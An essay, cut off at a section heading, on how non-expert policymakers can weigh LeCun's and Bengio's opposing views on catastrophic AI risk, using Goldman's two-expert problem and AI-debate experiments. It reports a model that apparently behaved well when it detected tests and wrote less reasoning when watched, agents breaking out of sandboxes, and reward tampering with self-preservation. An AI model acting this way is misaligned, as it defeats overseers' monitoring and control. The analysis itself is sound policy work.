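# Communicating Catastrophic AI Risk to Policymakers Who Cannot Judge the Technical Dispute

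## Who has to decide, and what LeCun and Bengio disagree about

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Policymakers (legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff) have to decide whether to do anything about it, and the computer scientists who could advise them disagree.

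Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known case of experts disagreeing about this risk. They and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI systems. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now heads AMI Labs. After interviewing him, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. A legislator who respects both men gets opposite advice and cannot check either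 view.

Political leaders are split too. Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026. Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI companies to talks on how to "pace the frontier".

### How much time and knowledge policymakers have

The most detailed account of what legislators know comes from Leticia García Martínez, who works for ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Between late 2024 and May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant they had occasionally used ChatGPT for something like a speech. Their staff knew slightly more.

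That figure is one person's impression, and her employer benefits if legislators need briefings. But people who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI probably care about it more than colleagues who ignore the invitation, so the share across a whole parliament could easily be higher.

Small staffs explain much of it. According to her figures, an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in such an office can spend a week reading about neural networks. Several of the people she met also said their usual visitors on this subject are technology firms that come to describe the benefits.

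*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) gives a rougher count for the US Congress. It used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on several measures, including how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as good as a human expert at nearly any mental task. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in one party. The search found no substantial quotation from 151 members, a little over a quarter of Congress.

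This exercise can probably be trusted for the broad picture, but not for any single member. The author, who posts under a pseudonym, calls it "inherently subjective and noisy" and admits letting AI write much of the code. A blank can mean either that a member never gave a speech or that the model missed it. Members may well also have private views that no web search will find.

When members of Congress raise the question in person, they get bare conclusions. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Rep. Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered "I don't think it's going to kill us" and added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by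 Rep. Dave Min's office. Crane's question was fair, but he had no way to test the answer. The session also covered chatbots handling sensitive federal data, fake pornography, military targeting, energy use and how a district can attract AI firms.

### Loss of control, and the steps it takes to explain it

Some routes to catastrophe require a person who intends harm, such as a terrorist who gets an AI's help with a weapon. LeCun and Bengio disagree most about another route, loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Loss of control doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone, though García Martínez often encountered the assumption that it does. She answers that a system need only work out, correctly, that its developers' intended strategy is not the one that best serves its goal.

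She also ran into the problem of inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. A member who has only used a chatbot to draft speeches has to accept six claims before loss of control seems plausible: (1) engineers train these systems on data and do not write their behaviour line by line; (2) a trained system can therefore pursue something its makers did not intend; (3) companies are now building agents, which take actions on their own; (4) agents may become far more capable than today's; (5) a capable agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off; and (6) the people in charge might notice too late. One staffer, who told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", had stopped at the fourth claim. Another listener had stopped at the sixth, sure that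 a company's board would step in because that is a board's job.

LeCun's conclusion is easier to believe because it fits what people see when a chatbot bungles a request. Being easier to believe has no bearing on whether it is right, and the half of his case about what should replace chatbots is as hard to follow as Bengio's argument.

### What each man holds in late 2026

LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 that large language models, the technology inside ChatGPT and its rivals, are very limited and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word. LeCun instead wants systems built on "world models", which learn an internal picture of how their surroundings behave and use it to anticipate what will happen next. His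 own version is called JEPA, for Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture.

Bengio's case never depended on language models, so this does not refute it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he granted that fundamental pieces were missing and wrote that his concern "does not rest on the assumption that scaling and engineering will suffice". He worries that somebody will find the missing pieces, and LeCun is among the people looking for them.

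In 2023, Bengio estimated with 95% confidence that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away; before ChatGPT, he would have said 20 to 100. In May 2026, he was warning of a risk of extinction within ten years from machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. LeCun gives no date, but expects machines to reach the level of a rat, then a dog, and only later a human, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* on the French site Developpez. The article also reports that he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe close to zero.

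LeCun thinks keeping such machines under control is ordinary engineering. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did as they were told, and the sandboxes (sealed-off environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

Bengio believes that safe advanced AI is possible and that the industry is not building it, but people often quote only the gloomy part of his view. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that nobody knows how to make AGI behave as its developers intend, and that those who see no cause for worry cannot produce a method for reliably controlling even current systems. By January 2026, his own research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", according to Goldman's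 *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026). LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor other AI agents in real time and raise an alarm when an action looks dangerous. He distrusts the usual alternative, reinforcement learning, because he thinks training by trial and error encourages systems to chase their goals regardless of damage, according to *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт.

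LeCun and Bengio want nearly opposite things from governments. LeCun wants them to regulate particular applications, leave research alone and protect open-source development. He argues that whoever controls AI will control what people read and hear, and has said, "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Bengio wants treaties and international institutions. In October 2026 he and Hinton were among 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI, along with isolation of models from outside networks during testing, independent supervision of those tests and a register of serious cybersecurity incidents. LeCun did not sign, and he described the incidents behind the letter as engineering failures that give no evidence of an existential threat (*400 учёных потребовали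 международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*, 2026). The same month, Bengio appealed directly to the staff of the leading labs and admitted that he had himself played down such warnings for years (*Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, 2026).

LeCun and Bengio agree on more than a hearing with one of them on each side would suggest. LeCun accepts that machines will one day be more intelligent than people, and said so in 2023 (Gizmodo, *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, 2023). Both men distrust the industry's current design, LeCun because he finds it too weak and Bengio because he finds it unsafe, and each leads an organisation that is building an alternative. Both also fear concentrated power, and Bengio wants to be sure that no single person, company or government can abuse AGI. The letter's first demand, that developers cut models off from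 outside networks during tests, seems to follow equally from LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes and Bengio's fear of losing control.

### Would LeCun's machine obey? Three exchanges

A local technical dispute is a disagreement about a single step of a technical argument, when only specialists can check that step. The dispute over whether LeCun's preferred kind of AI would stay obedient is a good example because it starts in plain language that most people could follow.

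According to the Developpez summary, LeCun expects future AI systems to pursue precise objectives within built-in guardrails. Roughly, such a system would use a world model to predict the results of various plans for a task, discard the plans the guardrails forbid, and carry out the best of the rest. He sees no reason for it to seek power, because he thinks the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that if intelligence brought that urge with it, Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

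Bengio's reply does not assume that the machine wants power. His 2024 essay imagines an AI with a main goal, G, and a safety instruction, S, that forbids certain actions. S is only an approximation, because nobody can write it out completely. If there is an easy way to reach G without violating S under any interpretation, there is no problem. Otherwise the AI has to search harder, and it tends to find plans that follow the letter of S but violate its spirit, much as corporate lawyers find loopholes in tax codes. A careful listener can judge this exchange at least in part, by noticing that the remark about Einstein addresses a claim about motives and so does not answer Bengio's argument about loopholes.

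A defender of LeCun could reasonably answer that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous should also be intelligent enough to understand what people mean by harm. With an excellent world model, it would know which loopholes its owners would hate. Bengio raised a version of this argument himself in the 2023 FAQ. He responds that a machine can understand what we want without doing it.

In the design just described, a component determines which plans survive by classifying each imagined outcome as acceptable or not. Did engineers write that component by hand, or did it learn from examples? If it learned, does it still classify outcomes correctly when a plan is unlike anything in the examples? Could a powerful search find outcomes that the component accepts and a person would not? A specialist would want to see the mathematics and some experiments before taking a side. A legislator can understand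 these questions and ask them at a hearing, but can't tell whether a fluent answer is sound.

The third exchange, which sounds easier, is about whether repeated correction can make AI safe. The defender says this is how aviation, cars and nuclear power became safe. Engineers built aeroplanes, some crashed, and the next ones were better. The Developpez article gives this as a reason why LeCun might be right. Bengio doubts that people would get many rounds of correction against a machine smarter than the best legal team. He also raises reward tampering, in which a system seizes the mechanism that scores its behaviour. The system then has a reason to keep control of that mechanism, and so has an interest in its own survival that nobody programmed.

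Both halves of this rely on common sense, which is not enough to judge the aeroplane comparison. The comparison holds if early failures are visible and survivable. Whether they would be depends on how the guardrail component fails, which the listener already could not judge.

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, has to recognise when another system takes a dangerous action, including one that nobody has thought of yet. A legislator would again have to take on trust that it can do this reliably in unusual cases.

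### Why no theory or test settles it

An engineer who designs a bridge can calculate the load it will bear and show a regulator the calculation, but AI developers have no equivalent. They choose how a system learns, and training produces a mass of numbers that they can inspect but mostly cannot interpret. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as guessing that "maybe" 3% of how these systems work is now understood. No one can yet determine a trained network's goals by inspecting it. The systems at the centre of the argument, LeCun's finished world-model system and Bengio's superhuman agent, cannot be inspected at all because they do not exist.

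Tests on current systems help less than one would hope. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of Astra, an OpenAI model. Around half the time, the model detected that it was being tested, and it may have behaved well for that reason. Testers also checked its written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wrote down much less when they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Rodriguez is arguing for a slowdown, and her account is second-hand. But even a flawless test of Astra would not settle this dispute, because LeCun could say that Astra is the wrong kind of machine, and Bengio that it is too weak to matter.

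Real events have not narrowed their disagreement either. LeCun sees the Hugging Face break-in as an example of bad containment. The Straits Times reports that Bengio sees this kind of autonomous action, by agents able to get through any company's defences, as the central threat.

Bengio's 2023 FAQ contains a small formula that shows how much room this leaves. He asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and regulation do not change much. A is the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. B is the probability that someone would then deliberately order it to do something catastrophic. C is the probability that someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. D is the probability that existing defences would protect us anyway.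 The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

where the middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose a listener knows nothing and puts one half everywhere. The result is about 19%. Suppose another sets A, B and C at one in ten and trusts the defences nine times in ten. Now it is about 0.2%, roughly a hundred times smaller, and neither listener has made an error in arithmetic. LeCun's published views imply low values for A and C, Bengio's imply higher ones, and at present all four numbers are judgments. Bengio's own suggestion for filling them in was to poll experts.

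## How a non-expert can weigh two disagreeing experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the standard version of the legislator's problem, known as the two-expert problem: how can a novice justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other? He defines a novice as someone who has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and who won't become an expert before the decision is due. An MP with four staffers and a constituency to look after fits this definition well.

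Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. For experts, Goldman lists five things to check: their arguments for their own view and against each other's, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

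### Credentials and colleagues

Credentials are easy to look up but are little help in choosing between LeCun and Bengio. Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) ranks people who speak on a scientific question on eight levels, from laypersons at the bottom to prize-winning leaders of the field at the top. LeCun and Bengio are both at the top level, and they won the same prize.

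One could object that the two men won the prize for making neural networks learn, not for work on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Bengio came to that question late. Under Karl von Wendt's account of a 2023 debate between the two men, a commenter writing as Bengio said he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently begun to write about the subject. Bengio has since founded an organisation that works almost entirely on AI safety, so by 2026 he may have the better claim to expertise on control. LeCun could answer that designing a machine to pursue objectives within guardrails is also work on control, and that safety researchers get their standing from other safety researchers. Goldman takes that sort of worry seriously. He points out that credentials ultimately rest on the agreement of the people who award them, and he cites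 Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which had plenty of credentials but, Dawes argued, much less expertise.

Comparing how many experts hold each view seems more promising, and surveys can measure this. But the numbers are informative only to the extent that the experts formed their views independently, as Goldman shows with basic probability theory.

Call the disputed claim H, for instance "advanced AI poses a serious risk of loss of control". When an expert, X, asserts H, a listener should multiply the odds of H by the likelihood ratio:

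P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)

Suppose that X is three times as likely to assert H when it is true as when it is false. A legislator who began with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, should move to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If another expert, Y, then agrees, she should multiply again, this time by:

P(Y asserts H, if X asserts it and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, if X asserts it and H is false)

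If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, this ratio is also three. Together the two experts multiply the odds by nine, which brings the legislator to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay at three times their starting value. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. In an intermediate case, Y goes along with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the legislator ends at about 53%.

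The same arithmetic applies after she hears LeCun and Bengio. If she thinks they are equally reliable and independent, one opinion multiplies her odds by three and the other divides them by three, so she is back at 20%.

It is easy to overestimate the evidence in a long list of names. If each of the 400 signatures on the October 2026 letter were independent and raised the odds that the letter is right by only a tenth, together they would multiply those odds by more than ten quadrillion, which is not credible. The signatures are not independent, because people in one field read the same papers, and many will have signed partly because of who else had signed.

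Two experts' agreement can count as separate evidence even if one influenced the other. Goldman allows that one expert may learn of an argument from another, look hard for flaws the other never considered, find none that hold up, and only then agree. When Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings, then, a legislator would want to know whether Hinton would have noticed if Bengio were wrong, but she will rarely find out. Goldman rejects John Pollock's suggestion that she may assume independence unless she has evidence against it, because influence within a field is too common.

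LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued the sceptical side of the 2023 debate for different reasons. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, Mitchell held that superhuman AI was not possible in the foreseeable future, while LeCun held that it was, though important elements were missing, and that people would keep it docile. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Mitchell clearly had not copied her view from LeCun, so on Goldman's account her agreement should count for more than a follower's would. But they cannot both be right about the timing, so anyone who adopts their shared conclusion has to decide which of their reasons to reject.

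### What each man stands to gain

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The researchers may all have been sincere, but money can still influence which questions people ask and which results they consider worth publishing.

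LeCun has had a commercial stake in the dispute throughout. In June 2023, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023) introduced him as a vice-president and the chief AI scientist of Meta, which had much to lose from strict rules on AI. He now heads AMI Labs, which is building the world-model systems he recommends. His company would benefit if language models turned out to be a dead end, but could suffer if governments decided that advanced AI is too dangerous to build without a licence.

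Bengio runs a non-profit, LawZero, but he still has a stake in the dispute. A charity that tests a cancer drug usually has no reason to hope the drug fails, whereas LawZero exists because Bengio thinks AI is dangerous. If LeCun is right, there is much less need for LawZero's Scientist AI. Bengio's reputation outside computer science also now depends heavily on his warnings. Goldman describes another bias, shared by whole research communities, whose members may overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. AI safety researchers have that incentive, and so do people who raise money for new kinds of AI.

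Dates can help show whether an expert's interests shaped his views. Bengio became publicly alarmed in 2023 and founded LawZero in 2025, so the organisation cannot have caused his alarm. The alarm was also hard for him to admit, since it cast doubt on his life's work and on his years of playing down the danger. While LeCun was at Meta, his dismissal of catastrophic risk suited his employer, but his low opinion of language models did not, because Meta was investing heavily in them. He has kept both opinions since leaving, which suggests he held them sincerely all along, although his opinion of language models now serves his business interests.

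Goldman says that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, the novice may trust the second. Neither LeCun nor Bengio qualifies as unbiased. LeCun's stake is larger and more directly financial. That is a weak reason to discount his reassurances somewhat more than Bengio's warnings, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments are good.

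### Predictions that have come due

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without expertise of their own, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be one that anyone can answer later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, people who could not have made them can still recognise her ability.

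Some of LeCun's predictions can now be scored. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. A commenter on von Wendt's post who had watched the June 2023 debate reported that LeCun also predicted that language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later, the leading chatbots still run on them. LeCun could reply that a chatbot may repeat a fact about tables without having any working picture of a table, and that "soon" has no date attached. Still, a neutral scorer would mark the first prediction as a miss and the second as a miss so far.

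He has also been right about large things. In 2016 he made one of his best predictions, telling a major AI conference that machines would have to do most of their learning from data that no human had labelled. Language models learn this way, from raw text, which helps explain their success, though he thinks little of them.

Bengio's clearest miss is his pre-ChatGPT forecast for superhuman AI, which he gave up of his own accord in 2023. His revised forecast is for 2028 to 2043, so nobody can score it yet, and his extinction warning cannot be counted wrong before 2036. A correct prediction of extinction could never improve an expert's track record, because nobody would be left to assess it.

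Both men underestimated language models. Bengio responded by changing his forecast, and LeCun mostly by arguing that the new abilities matter less than they appear to. On the narrow question of how fast the present technology would improve, the record supports Bengio's current view better than LeCun's. Revising a forecast after a mistake is a good habit, but it doesn't show that Bengio predicts well, and he could have overcorrected.

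Track records help much less with the question that most divides LeCun and Bengio, which is whether we will keep control of machines that are generally more capable than people. Goldman's astronomer has predicted many eclipses, but nobody has yet built such a machine, so there are no past cases against which to check either man's predictions about control. Goldman is also most impressed by experts who pick the right answer from a huge number of possible ones, as engineers did when they landed a spacecraft on the Moon. The question of control has roughly two answers, so either man could be right by luck.

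Anyone who compiles such a record should check the experts' own words. Von Wendt's summary of the 2023 debate originally gave 10–50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. The commenter writing as Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement-learning researchers, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Von Wendt was sympathetic to Bengio and had just watched the debate, so a busy staffer working from newspaper reports would probably do worse.

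### Watching them argue

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which a non-expert cannot check, and exoteric ones, which a non-expert can. Most of the important steps in a technical argument are esoteric, so a non-expert may be unable to tell whether a premise is true or whether it supports the conclusion.

Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching two experts argue. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal whenever the other offers evidence, but the reverse never happens. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but can reasonably suspect that the expert who always has one knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from debating skill. He gives only slight weight to quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce them.

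The public had one good chance to weigh LeCun against Bengio on 22 June 2023, when the two met at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT, argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, then there were about 40 minutes of open discussion before the closing statements.

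Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organiser collected the closing votes by email. Von Wendt's post first reported 61% for the motion afterwards, and Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a 4% gain for the sceptics. After the debate page was updated, a reader commenting under von Wendt's post quoted the organiser's own tally as 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3% and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

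This is almost no evidence. Nobody has published how many people answered the email, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people did. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, almost exactly the result the organiser announced, because the larger side had more people to lose.

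The exchanges are more useful than the vote. According to von Wendt, LeCun argued that nobody would build AI that wasn't safe, and answered the worry about malicious users by saying that the good guys would have superior AI. A novice can see that this replies to the worry and that it depends on the good guys staying ahead. Mitchell said that a superintelligent machine would understand what people really wanted. Bengio's 2023 FAQ gives his usual answer, that understanding does not guarantee obedience, but a reader of von Wendt's post complained that neither Bengio nor Tegmark gave it on stage. A listener keeping score as Goldman suggests would have credited Mitchell with an unanswered point, though this would have reflected what Bengio and Tegmark happened to think of in the moment.

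Von Wendt and his readers also disagreed about who won the debate. Von Wendt, who admitted he was heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments and that their opponents relied on rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology. One reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men, but he still moved a little towards Bengio's position because the sceptics had said nothing he didn't already know. If people who follow the subject closely can watch the same debate and disagree about who argued better, a legislator should not expect the answer to be obvious.

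Written argument is a fairer test than live debate because it gives both sides time to find their best replies. Bengio does somewhat better than LeCun on this test. His 2024 essay answers the opposing arguments one at a time, whereas LeCun's remark about Einstein and his criticism of language models don't answer Bengio's main argument. But Bengio writes long essays, while LeCun mostly gives interviews, where nobody can answer a nine-part argument. Only a long written exchange in which each man had to answer the other's strongest point would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

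### Experiments with lay judges

Several research groups have tested whether people who lack the facts can identify the truth by listening to two debaters argue opposite sides. The groups wanted to know how humans might supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but the set-up is very close to Goldman's problem.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from the debate team. A judge saw a hard question about a science fiction story and two answers, one right and one wrong, but could not read the story. Two debaters who had read it each defended one of the answers, assigned at random. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked quotations so the judge knew they were word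 for word. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The scoring rewarded honest probabilities and deducted a little for each extra round.

The design required judges to start out ignorant, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. By the end of the debates, they chose correctly 84% of the time. In comparison sessions, the judge questioned a single expert who was equally likely to be defending the right or the wrong answer. There, judges chose correctly 74% of the time, and the sessions took longer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the single-expert sessions partway through the study.

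In a third of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after switching sides, so neither debater could address the judge's final reasoning. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, much as Bengio and Tegmark seem to have done on stage. When the judge consulted a single expert instead, 52% of the errors came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence.

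Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger version with language models as the debaters and human judges who had passed a training and selection stage. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time with one AI adviser and 88% with two opposed ones. Earlier readers who had the whole text the questions were about scored 89% on hard questions of this kind. The judges could have scored above 89%, because Khan and colleagues chose questions on which careful readers had all agreed.

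They also varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with other language models as judges. The judges' verdicts became more accurate when two opposing debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. If people respond the same way, a legislator should be most careful after an impressive meeting with one side. That applies equally to García Martínez and to the technology firms that usually visit. Hearing LeCun and Bengio together is probably better than hearing them on separate days, because each can correct what the other says.

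Debate does not always beat a single adviser. It did no better when Michael and colleagues replaced their student debaters with GPT-4, possibly because the model was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on real controversies instead of fiction. After an AI debate, human judges were right about COVID-19 claims 70.1% of the time, and debate again beat a single adviser. But people already have opinions about COVID-19, as they do about AI, which is not true of an obscure short story.

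Asking a chatbot to read a transcript and decide which expert won may not help a staffer, because debate can reinforce a chatbot's existing mistakes. In one set of tests in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave some AI judges correct beliefs in advance and others mistaken ones, and debate pushed both groups further towards what they already believed. In one version of the debate, judges with correct beliefs became 7.6 percentage points more accurate and judges with mistaken beliefs became 9.1 points less accurate. Better models may not have this fault, but a staffer could not easily tell whether a particular model does.

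These findings may not fully carry over to LeCun and Bengio, whose dispute has no equivalent of the story used in the reading experiments. Every question in those experiments had an answer in the story, both debaters had the story, and the judge could trust any quotation from it that software had verified. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only those quotations. In Goldman's terms, the software turned part of an esoteric argument into exoteric evidence. A dishonest debater could still choose misleading passages, but the opponent could then quote the lines around them.

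The legislator cannot look up whether a guardrail would hold against a machine far more capable than its designers, because no text contains the answer. She may also never find out whether she judged well, whereas the NYU judges learned the right answer after every debate and could adjust their methods. And exactly one debater was right in those experiments, but LeCun and Bengio could each be partly wrong.

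A committee could still borrow some of the method for a hearing. It might ask both experts to put their claims in writing and to quote each other's words when they disagree, so that staff can at least check whether each has represented the other fairly. It might also require anyone who cites a test to hand over the full results. This would clear up the part of the dispute that non-experts can judge. The committee should also not end the session just after it has changed its mind.

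### Whether to be moved at all

Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to him and his successors, agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the technical issue directly, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably leave people with better-justified beliefs. If that is right, perhaps a sensible layperson should not be swayed by either expert.

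Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a good case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) that most people are right to hear a valid argument and still not accept its conclusion. When he was younger, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten the chronology of the ancient world, and found him completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks with incompatible theories were nearly as persuasive. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he should stop trying and believe what professors of the subject believe.

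The reasoning fits Goldman's formula. If a false theory is as likely as a true one to come with an argument that sounds convincing to you, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and hearing one should not change your view. A legislator who hears six plausible steps to human extinction and remains unmoved may therefore be reasonable, even if she can't say which step is wrong. The same is true of a legislator who is not reassured to hear that aeroplanes became safe through trial and error.

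The experiments partly support Alexander. He had been reading one-sided books in turn, which resembles listening to a series of single advisers, the setting in which Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill did harm. When both sides were present and there was evidence to check, ordinary judges were right more than four times in five. So it is too strong to say that non-experts are helpless in general, but that looks about right for the steps of the LeCun–Bengio dispute that cannot be checked.

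Alexander's fallback doesn't work here. He could reject Velikovsky and trust the professors because the professors agreed, but here the experts themselves, LeCun and Bengio, disagree. A legislator who refuses to be persuaded falls back on whatever she believed before, which for most people is that life will go on roughly as usual. This happens to be close to LeCun's conclusion. It may be a good default, given how many prophecies of doom have failed, but she should recognise that she holds it by default and not because LeCun won the argument.

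Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople. She thinks that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can judge which scientists to trust by looking at their expertise, their honesty and their willingness to answer criticism. Her most useful test is for what she calls dialogic irrationality, which is repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Her example is an evolution denier who says that there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist responds by describing a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged animal to the modern whale. The denier then repeats the original claim, and even a listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

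The test does not clearly count against either LeCun or Bengio. LeCun repeats himself about language models, but he has also proposed a way to keep his own machines under control, and Bengio has replied to it. Bengio repeats his warnings, but he has also changed his forecasts in response to evidence. Anderson's signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, which both men have to some degree. They also include faking data and persistently misrepresenting opponents, which neither man has been shown to have done. Her signs of irresponsibility include taking a case to the press or politicians before experts. Both men now spend a good deal of time with the press and politicians, but each has also argued his case among colleagues for years.

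Anderson's method works best on her own main example, climate change. In 2011, a simple web search quickly led to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which put the chance that humans had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or higher. It also led to a review in which 75% of the papers accepted human-caused warming and the rest took no position. Laypeople did not have to choose between two eminent experts, because experts in the field had already reached a consensus. Where there is no consensus, Anderson says that laypeople should suspend judgment.

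Suspending judgment is different from believing that nothing will happen. At the Munk Debate, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. A legislator who had no idea which of them to believe, and gave the two figures equal weight, would estimate the risk at about 5%. To reach an estimate close to the asteroid figure, she would have to be almost certain that LeCun was right, and nothing in his credentials, interests or track record justifies trusting him over Bengio with that much certainty.

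A sceptic can fairly object that averaging experts' estimates rewards whoever names the largest number. If parliaments made averaging the rule, every lobby with a frightening story would learn to claim a 10% chance of catastrophe. A legislator can protect herself only by choosing carefully whose estimates she averages, which requires knowing what the wider field thinks.

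## Expert surveys, joint statements and scientific panels

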